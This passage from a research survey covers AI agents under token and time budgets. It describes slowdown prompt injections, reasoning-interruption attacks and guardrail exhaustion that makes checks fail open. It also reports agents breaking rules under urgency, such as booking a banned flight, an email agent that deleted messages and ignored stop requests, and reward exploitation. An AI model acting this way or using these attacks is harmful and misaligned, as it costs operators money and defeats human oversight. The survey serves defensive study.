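with a minimum of 0. An estimate that misses R scores 0, and so does declaring the task impossible. Suppose the agent went on to use 1,000 tokens. An estimate of 900 to 1,100 scores 0.8. One of 600 to 1,500 scores only 0.1 because it is so wide, and one of 700 to 950 scores 0.

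Agents that were better at the tasks weren't reliably better at estimating them; the correlation was only about 0.35. On SWE-bench, Opus resolved the most issues (71.9%), but its estimates contained the true figure only 30.3% of the time, compared with 44.3% for GPT-5.2 Instant, which resolved 57.8% of issues. The highest rate for any agent on any task was 50.2%, by Gemini in Warehouse.

The estimates were too low more often than too high in all twenty combinations of model and environment, and weaker models tended to be more optimistic. On failed runs, agents' predictions of success dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run. Agents revised their estimates as they worked, but this did not always make them more accurate. Gemini's predictions of success or failure in Sokoban were more accurate over the whole run than at the first turn, while Qwen's on SWE-bench were less accurate.

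A harness can make a crude estimate of what a task still needs without asking the agent. If the gym's agent has used 20,000 tokens on the first 4 of 12 equal batches, it would need another 40,000 at the same rate. In Warehouse, the agents' own estimates were usually better than this kind of estimate for storage space, but often about as good for money.

### Stopping runs that look hopeless

Lin and colleagues also calculated what would happen if a harness stopped each run the first time the agent declared the task impossible. Stopping then would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens on failed runs and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. In the table, false alarms are the share of estimates on successful runs in which the agent wrongly declared the task impossible.

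| Model | Failed runs stopped | Tokens saved on failed runs | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 124 of 215 | 64.1% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 123 of 221 | 55.7% | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 101 of 183 | 49.6% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 140 of 306 | 38.8% | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 62 of 169 | 28.2% | 2.2% |

These savings are larger than one might expect given how late agents recognized failure, but a single alarm ends the run, even if the agent would have been optimistic again at the next turn. The savings were largest in Warehouse and SWE-bench and close to zero on Search-R1, where runs were too short for the rule to help.

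Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on what a finished task is worth. Suppose 100 runs cost $1 each and half of them fail. A rule that saves half the tokens on failed runs saves $25. If the rule also loses three successes, it is worthwhile only when a finished task is worth less than about $8.

That calculation leaves out the harm that half-finished work can do. Abandoning a Sokoban puzzle hurts nobody, but the gym's agent might declare its task impossible just after activating the new subscriptions. A harness that uses such a rule should therefore wait until it is safe to stop, or undo the work before stopping. This is less of a problem for the coding agents' stopping rules described earlier, because they wait until the agent's tests pass.

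### What training improved

Training helped most with predicting whether a run would succeed. Lin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to make estimates for Sokoban puzzles. Training on examples raised its accuracy at predicting success or failure from 25.5% to about 90%. This could overstate the model's ability if most of the runs failed, since always predicting failure would then score well. Even the much larger Qwen3-235B solved only 7.0% of these puzzles.

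Predicting how many more tokens the model would need was harder. Before training, 10.5% of its estimated ranges contained the true figure. After training on examples and then reinforcement learning, 47% did, and the midpoint was typically off by 28%. Training on ranges 1,000 tokens wide raised the share above 90%, but the typical error rose to 170%, which is too imprecise for planning. Reinforcement learning without the examples failed because the model either declared everything impossible or exploited the reward with badly formatted output.

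The same training gave better results in two other environments, with estimates containing the true figure 56.7% of the time in Search-R1 and 78.5% of the time for costs in Warehouse. On SWE-bench, the closest of the four to everyday agent work, the trained model used the required format only about half the time and produced no estimates that the researchers could score for accuracy. Models trained on Sokoban and tested on Search-R1, or the reverse, kept only 17% to 36% of their reward. A developer who wants reliable estimates would probably have to train on runs from their own agent and task.

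### Agents that ran out and agents that stopped too soon

Lin and colleagues asked agents for estimates but did not enforce a limit. *Agent in a Bottle* (Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues, October 2026) enforced limits on both time and tokens. Each agent received a file of 2.6 to 5.6 million items and had to answer the same question about every one, such as whether a product matched a shopper's search. Sending every item to a large model would have cost far too much (about $17,000 for Claude Opus 5 on the shopping task), so the agent had to build something cheaper, such as a program or a small trained model. It had ten hours and 5 million tokens, with output tokens counting double and reused input tokens counting a tenth. The agent could check its remaining budget at any time and was told that the harness would end the run at either limit.

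Ten models attempted three tasks twice each. Of the 60 runs, 21 hit the token limit, and eight of those left no output file. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for four of the eight. In one of its runs, a summary of its reasoning mentioned monitoring the budget. The model then started a script that labeled thousands of examples through paid calls to a model, and the budget ran out soon afterward. Checking the remaining budget before an action helps little unless the agent also estimates how much of it the action will use.

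In the other 13 runs that hit the limit, an output file already existed, so the harness could score it. An agent can make sure there is a file to score by writing a rough answer for every item early and improving the answers while the budget lasts. It then works like the anytime algorithms described earlier.

Other agents stopped far too soon. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite opened the input file with a tool that showed only the first 49 lines and warned that it had cut off the rest. The agent concluded that the file contained only 49 items, answered those and marked the task complete. It had about 4.95 million tokens left, so a larger budget could not have prevented this mistake.

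To measure the limit's effect, Sonthalia and colleagues repeated the 21 runs that had hit it, still stating the budget but no longer enforcing it. Some models did much better. On a task of detecting AI-written text, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, Opus 5's average rose from 0.713 to 0.929. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 0.184 to 0.386 on extracting product details, but by only 0.074 on the shopping task. Across all 60 runs, the number scoring clearly below what the same model achieves when it answers items one at a time fell only from 48 to 47. Some of the differences may be luck, since these were fresh runs, but they suggest that continuing can rescue a sound approach that needed more time and does little for a poor one.

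### Showing agents their remaining budget

Those agents had to ask how much budget they had left. A harness can instead include the figure in every tool result. In *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) allowed agents 120 commands for each step of a longer coding task and added a count of the commands used so far to every tool result. They explain that agents otherwise tended to spend the whole budget exploring the code and submit nothing. They mention this only as a reason for their setup and give no measurements.

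Evidence from search agents suggests that showing an agent its budget does little without training. In *One Policy, Any Budget* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026), small open models answered factual questions with a limited number of searches. Early in training, the harness showed the model its used and remaining searches at every turn, while the budget shrank from five searches to one. Later, it gave the model only the total at the start.

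With Qwen2.5-7B and five searches, the trained model answered 43.1% of questions correctly, averaged over seven benchmarks. An untrained method that shows the remaining budget at every turn scored 22.7%, slightly below the 26.6% of another untrained method that doesn't show it. Most of the gap between trained and untrained models comes from learning to search, because the best method trained without this budget schedule reached 40.3%. The budget training added about three points and made the searches more productive. On one benchmark, a trained Llama model got 0.378 right answers per search, compared with 0.297 for the best alternative.

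The model learns to save searches because a correct answer earns a bonus based on the share of the budget left over. If the model uses two of its five searches, the bonus starts at 0.6. The bonus shrinks if another attempt at the same question was right with fewer searches. It also counts for less on questions that the model usually gets wrong, where saving searches is a poor goal. In a test with Qwen3-4B, giving the bonus its full weight on every question lowered accuracy from 37.5% to 35.4%.

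The trained models kept improving when Sun and colleagues allowed them six to eight searches, more than they had in training. The models trained under a fixed token cap, by contrast, hardly used a larger budget. Training with varied budgets may explain the difference, but the tasks and types of budget differ too much to be sure.

### Does pressure make agents skip checks?

An agent that knows its budget is running short might skip a safety check or a confirmation to save time. Jiang and Tang (2026) offer some evidence for this in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, although they didn't test budgets directly. They took 1,000 tasks, mostly from three agent benchmarks, and added strict rules, such as using only approved vendors or asking the user to confirm expensive actions. In the high-pressure versions, the request was worded as urgent and the rules made the goal harder or even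 impossible to reach. The first pair of figures in the table is the average share of applicable rules that the agent followed at each step.

| Model | Rules followed, low → high pressure | Goals reached, low → high pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.6% → 32.2% | 13.1% → 9.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.8% → 32.8% | 12.2% → 11.6% |
| Llama-3-70B | 43.1% → 39.7% | 48.1% → 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.2% → 46.8% | 66.3% → 58.5% |
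| GPT-4o | 71.1% → 54.5% | 60.9% → 69.0% |

In one task, a traveler had to reach Tokyo by nine in the morning, and the rules banned flying. The agent searched for trains and found that the fastest would arrive five hours late. It then booked a flight as an "exception", citing the urgency. When the prompt left out the urgent wording, the agent refused and explained that no permitted route would arrive in time.

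Jiang and Tang interpret their results as agents giving up safety to get the job done. GPT-4o fits that description because it broke more rules and reached more goals. Llama fits it slightly. The other three models broke more rules but reached fewer goals, which looks more like a general decline under difficult conditions.

The experiment can't separate the effects of a deadline or step limit from those of urgent wording and conflicting rules. Agents also followed fewer rules in a preliminary test in the same study that lengthened the runs to more than fifty steps instead of tightening the step limit. *PropensityBench* (2025) is better designed to isolate time pressure, with eleven levels ranging from no deadline to one that has already passed.

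Repeating the rules prominently in the prompt didn't help GPT-4o, and neither did having it review its plan for violations. Under high pressure, it followed 51.1% of rules with the first measure and 52.9% with the second, compared with 54.5% with neither. Using a separate model call to remove urgent language and raw error messages before the planning model read them worked better. This raised Gemini's figure from 46.8% to 55.8%, but GPT-4o's only from 54.5% to 56.1%.

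All of these models are old by now, and newer ones may resist pressure better. In *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026), users pressed models to make a change that required a valid verification code. Five models, including two GPT-6 models, had 960 conversations each and never made the change without a valid code. They also acted on at least 98% of properly verified requests. Ministral 3B, a very small model, gave in 58 times in 672 conversations, mostly when the user claimed authority. The pressure came from people and the rule was simple, so the result may not apply to an agent with two steps left and five checks to make.

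### How summaries lose instructions

An agent may also skip a check because the instruction to make it is no longer in its context. The best-known case involves OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, asked it to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete. Her post, which Willison (2026) reproduces, quotes her instruction as "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the summary left out the instruction. The agent began deleting emails and continued despite her messages telling it to stop, until she ran to the computer it was using.

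The account comes from Yue, so AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes the events as reported. The cause is also less certain than the story suggests. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that she had already deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find, and that she might have missed something. The lost instruction also can't explain why the agent ignored her later messages, since she sent them after the compaction.

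*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation with gpt-oss-120b and a similar instruction. The harness compacted the context when it passed 100,000 tokens, and a scripted message then told the agent to continue but didn't give it permission to delete anything. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted emails before compaction, but it did afterward in 30. The compaction summary kept the instruction in only 25 sessions. The agent broke the rule in 2 of those (8%) and in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had lost the instruction (37%).

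*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) found nearly the same rate across seven models and 1,323 test runs. Agents broke the rule in 38% of cases when the summary omitted it and in none when the summary kept it. Omitting the rule increased violations of an organization's own policies far more than violations of general safety norms, which a model may follow without an instruction.

Summaries seem most likely to lose instructions about how to work and what to leave alone. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) examined 269 instructions that users gave in 44 real coding sessions. Summaries lost 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can recover a forgotten feature by looking at its files, but the files don't show that the user said not to touch the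 payment code.

The losses grow over a long run. One benchmark in the same study states three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of them, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the summarizing prompt included an explicit instruction to keep constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 left out about half a rule per summary, compared with 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex. Compacting more often barely changed the test scores of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, so a developer who watches only the scores wouldn't notice the loss. Salle and colleagues didn't find that lost rules caused cheating, which began before the first compaction in their runs.

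This makes it hard for developers to decide when to compact. In one of Wang and colleagues' datasets, summaries of 10,000-token histories kept up to about 90% of instructions, and summaries of longer histories kept fewer. But compacting early means compacting more often, and each new summary can permanently omit an instruction.

A better solution is to store the rules separately from the summary. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message, copy any standing instructions to a list and attach the list after compaction. The list contained more than 90% of the instructions. In a test with two options, where guessing would score about 50%, agents chose the permitted option 93% to 96% of the time with the list and about 54% without it. Chen also brought violations back to zero by pinning the rule in the context, which took about 47 tokens. But agents can still break a rule that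 is in the context. When the researchers restated the instruction right after compaction in the inbox experiment, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. For actions as hard to reverse as deleting email, having the harness block the tool until the user approves is safer.

### Checkpoints, undo and all-or-nothing changes

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the work. The harness can easily undo changes to files by restoring one, but restoring the gym's member list would not return money that a billing service has already taken. A database transaction is a group of changes that takes effect only if every part succeeds. The gym can't get this guarantee from two unconnected services, but it could come closer by having the agent write and test a script for the activations and cancellations before changing anything. The harness would then run the script without more tokens from the model,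 so the token limit could no longer interrupt the work between the two steps, although a time limit still could.

These arguments rest on how the techniques work. The experiments above don't measure how often undo or all-or-nothing changes save an interrupted agent, but they do offer some evidence on resuming. Avilla's hosted agent, described at the start, finished its work once its spending cap went up. Resuming was easy in this case because the agent still had its files and full history and had only been writing a survey.

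Resuming is harder for a new agent that has only the files. In Ma and colleagues' coding benchmark, each task chain has five connected steps, and a fresh session starts every step with whatever code the last one left, even if that step failed. In a test with Qwen3.7-plus, sessions given no information about the earlier steps used 30.0% of the existing functions they should have built on. A short list of those functions and what they did raised this to 67.8%. Supplying the complete code instead gave 29.2%, no better than giving no information, and the agent often rewrote functions that already existed. The short list also encouraged the agent to reuse the functions, which the complete code didn't, so the wording may explain part of the difference. The share of steps that passed all their tests hardly changed.

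Salle and colleagues also found that a complete record isn't enough. They saved the agent's full history to a file before each compaction and told the agent where to find it. On a benchmark of reproducing research papers, this made little difference for two models and lowered GPT-5.3-Codex's score from 0.38 to about 0.24. For the gym, a note that all 2,000 activations succeeded and no cancellations have started would probably help the next agent more than a full transcript. The agent should write that note after each step, because it may have no tokens left at the end.

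## Can attackers exploit budget limits, and do refusals survive a cut?

Attackers can make a model waste its budget by planting text in material it reads, and this has worked in tests on models as recent as Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. OpenAI's o1 models were easier to manipulate when they reasoned less. But in small open models, the decision to refuse a harmful request usually forms early, so cutting their reasoning short would probably leave most refusals intact. If a safety check runs out of budget, the system has to either block legitimate work or let actions through unchecked.

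### Planted text that lengthens reasoning

Many applications have a model read web pages, emails or code that strangers wrote. A prompt injection is text planted there to manipulate the model. Most prompt injections are meant to change what the model does, but a slowdown attack is meant only to make it reason for longer. Kumar, Roh and colleagues introduced this kind of attack in *OverThink* (2025) and have since tested it on newer models. The planted text gives the model an unrelated problem with many steps, which it works through before it answers the user. The answer usually stays correct and doesn't mention the extra problem, so the user notices only a delay, while whoever runs the application pays for the extra tokens.

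On SQuAD, a set of reading questions, the attack lengthened o1's reasoning from about 160 tokens to 7,440, a 46-fold increase, and every answer was still right. On FreshQA, a set of factual questions, the increase was only 13-fold, mainly because o1 normally reasons for longer on those questions. Under attack, o1 averaged between 7,100 and 7,700 tokens in all five of the study's tests. That total is more useful than the ratio for setting a budget. It would fit within the 25,000 tokens that OpenAI recommends reserving, so the attack would only raise the bill. With a cap of 4,000 tokens, the model would typically run out before it started answering.

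Attackers don't always want the budget to run out. *OTora* (2026), which tests similar attacks on agents, counts an early failure as a success for the defender, because an agent that finishes its task correctly can waste far more before anyone investigates.

### Newer models and coding agents

Newer models have not become more resistant. Kumar and colleagues found that o3-mini and GPT-5 both used about 560 reasoning tokens on FreshQA without an attack. Under attack, o3-mini used 2,180 and GPT-5 used 3,610. Claude 3.7 Sonnet used 1,710 tokens under attack and Claude Fable 5 used 3,900, which costs about 20 cents per question at Fable 5's price. The Claude comparison is weaker evidence because Fable 5 may also reason for longer without an attack.

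The researchers also planted text in files that coding agents read: a project's README, its code, and skill files, which give an agent instructions for a type of task. The table shows average reasoning tokens.

| Agent and model | No attack | README | Code | Skill file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 186 | 729 | 752 | 795 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 225 | 319 | 253 | 622 |
| OpenCode, Kimi K2.6 | 722 | 8,716 | 7,269 | 9,175 |

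The agents' programs still passed all their tests. Claude Code looks fairly resistant in the table, but its non-reasoning output grew from about 2,500 tokens to 10,500 in the skill-file test. The agents often wrote extra files to solve the planted problem, so a developer who monitors only reasoning tokens would miss most of this increase.

It isn't clear how often such attacks happen outside experiments. *Clawdrain* (2026) points out that there is little evidence from deployed agents about attacks through skill files.

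### Limiting the damage

Text filters catch only some of these attacks. According to *ReasoningBomb* (2026), several earlier methods produced gibberish, which a filter for improbable text detects easily. The attack text in *OverThink* reads normally, and it passed all three injection detectors that Kumar and colleagues tried.

Having another model paraphrase the retrieved material worked better, bringing reasoning down to between 0.5 and 1.5 times its normal length. But accuracy was 40% to 50%, compared with 60% without an attack. These figures are rough, because the paper's text and table disagree on some results, and all the accuracies in this test are multiples of ten, which suggests it used few questions. The researchers also suggest basing the amount of reasoning on the user's own question, which the attacker can't alter, but they didn't test this.

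Enforcing limits outside the agent is more dependable. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) does this for simulated customer-service tasks. A trusted program divides each task into fixed steps and sets each step's budget once, based on what normal runs use. Retrying or replanning doesn't get the agent more tokens. A step that runs out can draw on a shared recovery reserve, which is also finite. The program checks progress against the business's own records rather than relying on the agent's reports.

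These attacks inflated the agent's total token use, including the text it had to read. The table shows results for Qwen3.8-Flash at the strongest level of each attack.

| Attack | Tokens without the limits | Tokens with them | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 179,000 | 180,000 | 0 points |
| One oversized tool result | 913,000 | 211,000 | −3 points |
| Junk text added to several tool results | 275,000 | 213,000 | −14 points |
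| Repeated false timeouts | 218,000 | 207,000 | +5 points |

The limits kept costs close to normal, but the attacker could still make tasks fail. Most of the tasks that succeeded depended on the reserve. Averaged over all strengths of each attack, the agent completed 55% to 64% of tasks with the reserve and 21% to 31% without it. This is some of the best evidence for holding tokens back, which the gym would have to do to undo its migration.

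### Attacks that end the reasoning early

Budget forcing depends on the marker that closes a model's reasoning, and attackers can interfere with it. *Token-Efficient Prompt Injection Attack* (2025) describes planted text that caused DeepSeek-R1 to reason and then return an empty answer. Cui and Zuo (2025), in *Practical Reasoning Interruption Attacks on Reasoning Large Language Models*, traced the fault to the model stopping without producing the marker, so the answer never began. When they added the marker to the unfinished output, the model wrote a coherent answer.

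Cui and Zuo then built an attack that does the opposite, making the marker appear too early. The rest of the reasoning then spills into the answer and can use up its token limit, especially when that limit is small. They tested the attack on two deployments of DeepSeek-R1, using 50 questions from each of three benchmarks. Under the conditions most favorable to the attack, the response lacked the correct answer 96% of the time on average. The spillover could also expose unsafe text that would otherwise have stayed in the reasoning.

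Cui and Zuo suggest two defenses, searching answers for stray markers and instructing the model to ignore them, but they report no tests of either. The marker that triggered the fault differed between DeepSeek's own service and other companies' deployments, so the fault probably depends on the surrounding software as well as the model. Their results cover only DeepSeek-R1 and don't show whether any 2026 model has this weakness. A harness should check for blank answers even when no limit was reached, because the first attack can produce one without using up the budget.

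### Does less reasoning make a model easier to manipulate?

Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (January 2025) that more reasoning often helps a model resist attacks. They varied how much o1-preview and o1-mini reasoned, without training them against the attacks. In one test, a web page contained the answer to a question and planted instructions to output a particular word. As the models reasoned more, the attack's success rate fell to zero in most settings.

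Forty people also tried to make o1-preview break its content rules, without knowing which of five reasoning levels they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts at the lowest level, about 16 at each of the three middle levels, and 22.6 at the highest. Prompts that had worked at other levels succeeded 36% of the time at the lowest level and 19% at the highest.

More reasoning didn't help when the rules were ambiguous. An automated attacker could often reword a dangerous request as a general question that the model was allowed to answer, and it succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning.

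The researchers also identified two ways to attack the reasoning itself. A "think less" attack gets the model to reason only briefly, and it worked much better on o1-mini than on o1-preview. "Nerd sniping" traps the model in long, unproductive reasoning. At all but the lowest level, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of runs with the longest reasoning than in typical runs, so the longer reasoning caused by a slowdown attack doesn't necessarily make a model safer.

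Other studies suggest that the benefit of longer reasoning depends on the model and on whether attackers can see its reasoning. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found that prolonging reasoning with budget forcing also made smaller open models more robust, but that it made them less robust when the attacker could see the reasoning. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning helps most in models that are already fairly robust.

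### Where the decision to refuse forms

Resisting a planted instruction is different from refusing a harmful request that the user makes openly. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, studied refusals in four open models, the largest with about 20 billion parameters. They trained a simple classifier on each model's internal activity at the first token of its reasoning. Given one request the model would refuse and one it would answer, the classifier correctly identified which was which 84% to 95% of the time. The token itself predicted almost nothing, so the information was in the internal activity.

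This shows that the outcome is predictable, but not that the later reasoning has no effect. To test that, the researchers cut each trace at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length and generated eight final responses from each cut. If q is the share of those responses that are refusals, then

disagreement = 4q(1 − q)

Disagreement is 0 when all the responses agree and 1 when they split evenly. The average was already below 0.2 at the first cut. A refusal rate of 95% would give 0.19.

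Of these experiments, this one is closest to a real cutoff, but low disagreement shows only that responses from the same cut agree. They could all differ from the response the full trace would have produced, though a second test makes that less likely. The researchers found places where the reasoning switched between leaning toward refusing and leaning toward complying, and compared responses from before and after each switch. In 71% to 92% of cases, the refusal rate did not change significantly.

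Turning reasoning off left the usual decision unchanged for 70% to 97% of requests. Three of the models complied more often with reasoning on, for both harmful and harmless requests, so less reasoning would make them more cautious. In contrast, gpt-oss-20b refused more often with reasoning on.

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, found that the reasoning has a larger effect on whether a model refuses. They generated five reasoning traces for each of 1,946 harmful or borderline requests, then five responses from each trace. In all four open models they tested, responses from the same trace varied much less than responses from different traces.

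They then selected 32 requests per model for which the outcome depended strongly on the trace, and regenerated the reasoning from each sentence onward. In a small Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, the first sentence often determined whether the model complied. For one harmful request, two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00. In gpt-oss-20b, the decision formed more gradually. The researchers excluded traces that hit the token limit, so their results don't directly show what happens when a limit cuts off the reasoning.

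### Do these findings conflict?

The two refusal studies are compatible because they emphasize different requests. Suppose that, out of 100 requests, a model consistently refuses or consistently answers 90, while its response to the other ten depends on which reasoning trace it writes. A perfect predictor that sees only the prompt would be right about the 90 and about half of the rest, for 95% accuracy, even though the trace decides the outcome for ten requests. Ri and colleagues measured across both kinds of request, while Yamaguchi and colleagues focused on requests like those ten.

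The OpenAI study mostly tested whether a model could keep to clear rules while an attacker tried to mislead it, which may require more reasoning than recognizing an openly harmful request. It varied how much reasoning the model was asked to do but let it finish, so it provides evidence about low effort rather than about reasoning cut off partway through.

Training probably matters too. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b to reason about its safety rules, and this was the model whose refusals formed gradually and became more common with reasoning. Cutting reasoning short could therefore do more harm to models trained this way, although none of these studies cut off the reasoning of a 2026 frontier model. A developer who wants to lower the effort setting to save tokens should first test that setting on planted instructions, especially if the agent reads untrusted pages.

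### When the safety check runs out

Many agents have a guardrail, a separate check that reads each proposed action and decides whether to allow it. Agents under pressure may skip checks, as described earlier, but a check can also start and fail to finish. The system then needs a default, which is either to block the action ("fail closed") or to allow it ("fail open").

In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the two defaults on ten tasks in a test shop. They limited each guardrail check to 30 seconds and planted text that made the guardrail reason for too long. Without the attack, checks took 1.3 seconds on average and the agent completed five of the ten tasks.

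- **Allowing unfinished checks:** The agent completed six tasks. In one, ten of its eleven steps timed out, and it entered payment details and submitted the order without review.
- **Blocking unfinished checks:** The system blocked 34 of 55 actions, and the agent completed three tasks.

The agent probably did slightly better with "allow" because the guardrail also wrongly blocks some legitimate actions. But with only ten tasks, a difference of one or two could be chance. The guardrail used GPT-4o-mini, an old model. In separate tests on eight models, including the newer Gemini 3 Flash, the attack lengthened reasoning by 13 to 63 times. Stronger models were also vulnerable, and sometimes reasoned for even longer.

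A token limit creates the same choice as a time limit. In another of the study's tests, a guardrail that used up its tokens passed malicious content it would normally have blocked. If several agents share a guardrail, one agent's prolonged check can also delay the others. One such check kept them waiting for about two minutes.

### Choosing between blocking and allowing

Whether to block or allow an action by default when its check is unfinished depends on how often such actions are harmful. The break-even rule for withheld answers also applies to this choice. If allowing a harmful action does H units of harm and blocking a legitimate one does B, blocking does less harm on average once the share of harmful actions exceeds B / (B + H).

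If a blocked purchase costs $2 in staff time and a fraudulent one costs $200, the shop should block purchases with unfinished checks once about 1% of them are fraudulent. That share, measured on ordinary days, can be misleading because an attacker can choose which checks run out of time or tokens.

Another option is to fall back on a faster check. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) found that simple rules took almost no time per task and small classifiers took 0.12 to 0.60 seconds, while a guardrail that reasoned about every action took 22.8 seconds. But fast checks make more mistakes. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested Llama-Guard-3-8B, a widely used classifier. In the test on ordinary rule violations, it missed 15% of violations and wrongly blocked 9% of legitimate cases. In the test on planted instructions, it missed 46% and wrongly blocked 10%.

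The last two columns below apply the planted-instruction figures to the shop and give the average cost per unfinished check.

| Default | Harmful actions allowed | Legitimate actions blocked | Cost if 0.5% are harmful | Cost if 5% are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 100% | 0% | $1.00 | $10.00 |
| Block | 0% | 100% | $1.99 | $1.90 |
| Use the classifier | 46% | 10% | $0.66 | $4.79 |

The classifier is the best choice when harmful actions are rare, and blocking is best when they are common. The classifier's error rates come from ordinary tests, so it could do worse on text designed to defeat a guardrail.

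Most published designs block when a check doesn't finish. *PolicyGuard* (2026), which stops coding agents from sending out confidential data, blocks a prompt if its check exceeds the time limit (ten seconds by default) or returns an unreadable result. The paper explains that a leak can't be reversed, whereas a false alarm only inconveniences the developer.

Blocking every action can be dangerous when the agent controls a machine. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a system for robots, rejects ordinary actions when a check fails but can approve a few emergency actions in advance, such as stopping, returning to a safe position or asking for help. A software agent could have a similar list. For example, the gym's agent might need permission to deactivate the new subscriptions even when its guardrail is not responding.

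The system can also pass the decision to a person. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), when an agent has used up its retries without fixing a problem, the guardrail blocks the tool call and sends a human the full history. This works best when alerts are rare. In the shop experiment, it could have produced up to 34 alerts for ten tasks.

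## What do test scores mean when runs are cut off?

When runs hit a limit, the score depends on the limit and the scoring rule as well as on the model. On one set of competition problems, a model scored 18.5% when it had to stop at 4,000 tokens and 61.6% when it was allowed to finish the attempt that crossed the limit. In tests of dangerous abilities, a tight limit can make a model look safer than it is.

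### Wrong, missing or guessed

When a run is cut off before it gives an answer, an evaluator can count it as wrong, leave it out of the average, or use software to look for an answer in the unfinished text. Suppose a model attempts 100 questions, finishes 60 and gets 54 of those right. If the 40 cut-off runs count as wrong, the score is 54%. If the evaluator leaves them out, the score is 54 out of 60, or 90%. If the software finds the right answer in ten of them, the score is 64%.

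The 90% is the most misleading of these figures because the finished runs are mostly on the easier questions. Assuming the finished runs wouldn't change, the model would score at least 54% with more tokens. Adding the 40% truncation rate gives an upper bound of 94%, which the model would reach if it got every truncated run right. The token limit could therefore be lowering the score by up to 40 percentage points.

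The bias reverses when a test counts bad behavior instead of right answers. If an agent runs out of tokens just before it would have leaked a password, no leak occurs, so the truncated run counts in its favor.

### Blank answers that looked like results

Heejin Jo (2026) nearly drew a false conclusion this way in *Committed Before Reasoning*. Jo told Qwen3-8B that a car wash was 100 meters away and asked whether to walk or drive there to wash a car. The right answer is to drive, since the car has to be there. Jo measured how often the model recommended walking under five system prompts.

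With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the model wrongly recommended walking in 45% to 95% of runs with reasoning on, depending on the prompt, and in 85% to 100% with reasoning off, so reasoning seemed to help. But 35 of the 105 reasoning runs made no recommendation, and when Jo read them, she found that 31 had stopped mid-thought. Jo repeated the reasoning runs with a limit of 4,096 tokens. None hit the limit, and the model recommended walking in 85% to 100% of them. Nine of the ten correct answers in the final data came from reasoning runs, so reasoning may help a little, but far less than the first results suggested.

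In *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models in twelve languages who invented things such as the radio, to measure how often a model credits one inventor and ignores the rivals. With reasoning on and a fixed output budget, GLM-5.1 gave a complete answer only about 23% of the time, and MiniMax-M2.7 about 80%. An answer cut off after naming Marconi but before naming Popov would have looked as if the model had ignored the Russian claim.

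The researchers switched off reasoning for these two models and doubled MiniMax's budget to 3,000 tokens, which raised the rates to about 95% and 99%. This repaired the data, but the audit's results for these models no longer describe them with reasoning on. Another model, Seed-2.0-Lite, averaged 1,520 tokens per answer, slightly more than its stated budget of 1,500. Many of its answers may have hit the limit too, unless the provider counted tokens differently.

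### The stopping rule can reverse a comparison

The two scores at the start of this section come from *Budget Boundary Effects in Test-Time Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), which reanalyzed 19,200 stored attempts by gpt-oss-20b at 120 competition problems. In the simulation, the model keeps making attempts at a problem until it has used its budget, up to a maximum of sixteen, and submits its most common finished answer. A strict rule stops the model at the limit and discards the unfinished attempt. A looser rule lets that attempt finish but doesn't start another. These are the results with a 4,000-token budget:

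| Effort label | Strict rule | Looser rule | Average tokens, looser rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 37.3% | 50.1% | 7,485 |
| High | 18.5% | 61.6% | 18,729 |

Low effort scores higher than high effort under the strict rule but lower under the looser one, although both rules have the same nominal budget. The study treats "low" and "high" only as labels because the stored prompts gave mixed instructions about effort. All of the improvement at high effort came from problems that had no finished answer under the strict rule, and it took almost five times the stated budget. With 32,000 tokens, scores under the two rules differed by at most 1.3 points.

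The looser rule still left 32% of the high-effort cases without an answer, because the study reused stored runs and the first attempt in these cases had hit a separate limit of 32,768 tokens when the archive's creators recorded it.

### Finding an answer in unfinished text

The software that finds the final answer in a model's output can also change how models rank. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (Jo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested five open models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with a limit of 4,096 tokens. When the software looked for exact phrases such as "Answer: C", the three Qwen3 models ranked 8B, 32B, 14B, from best to worst. When it accepted more variations of the phrase, the order was reversed.

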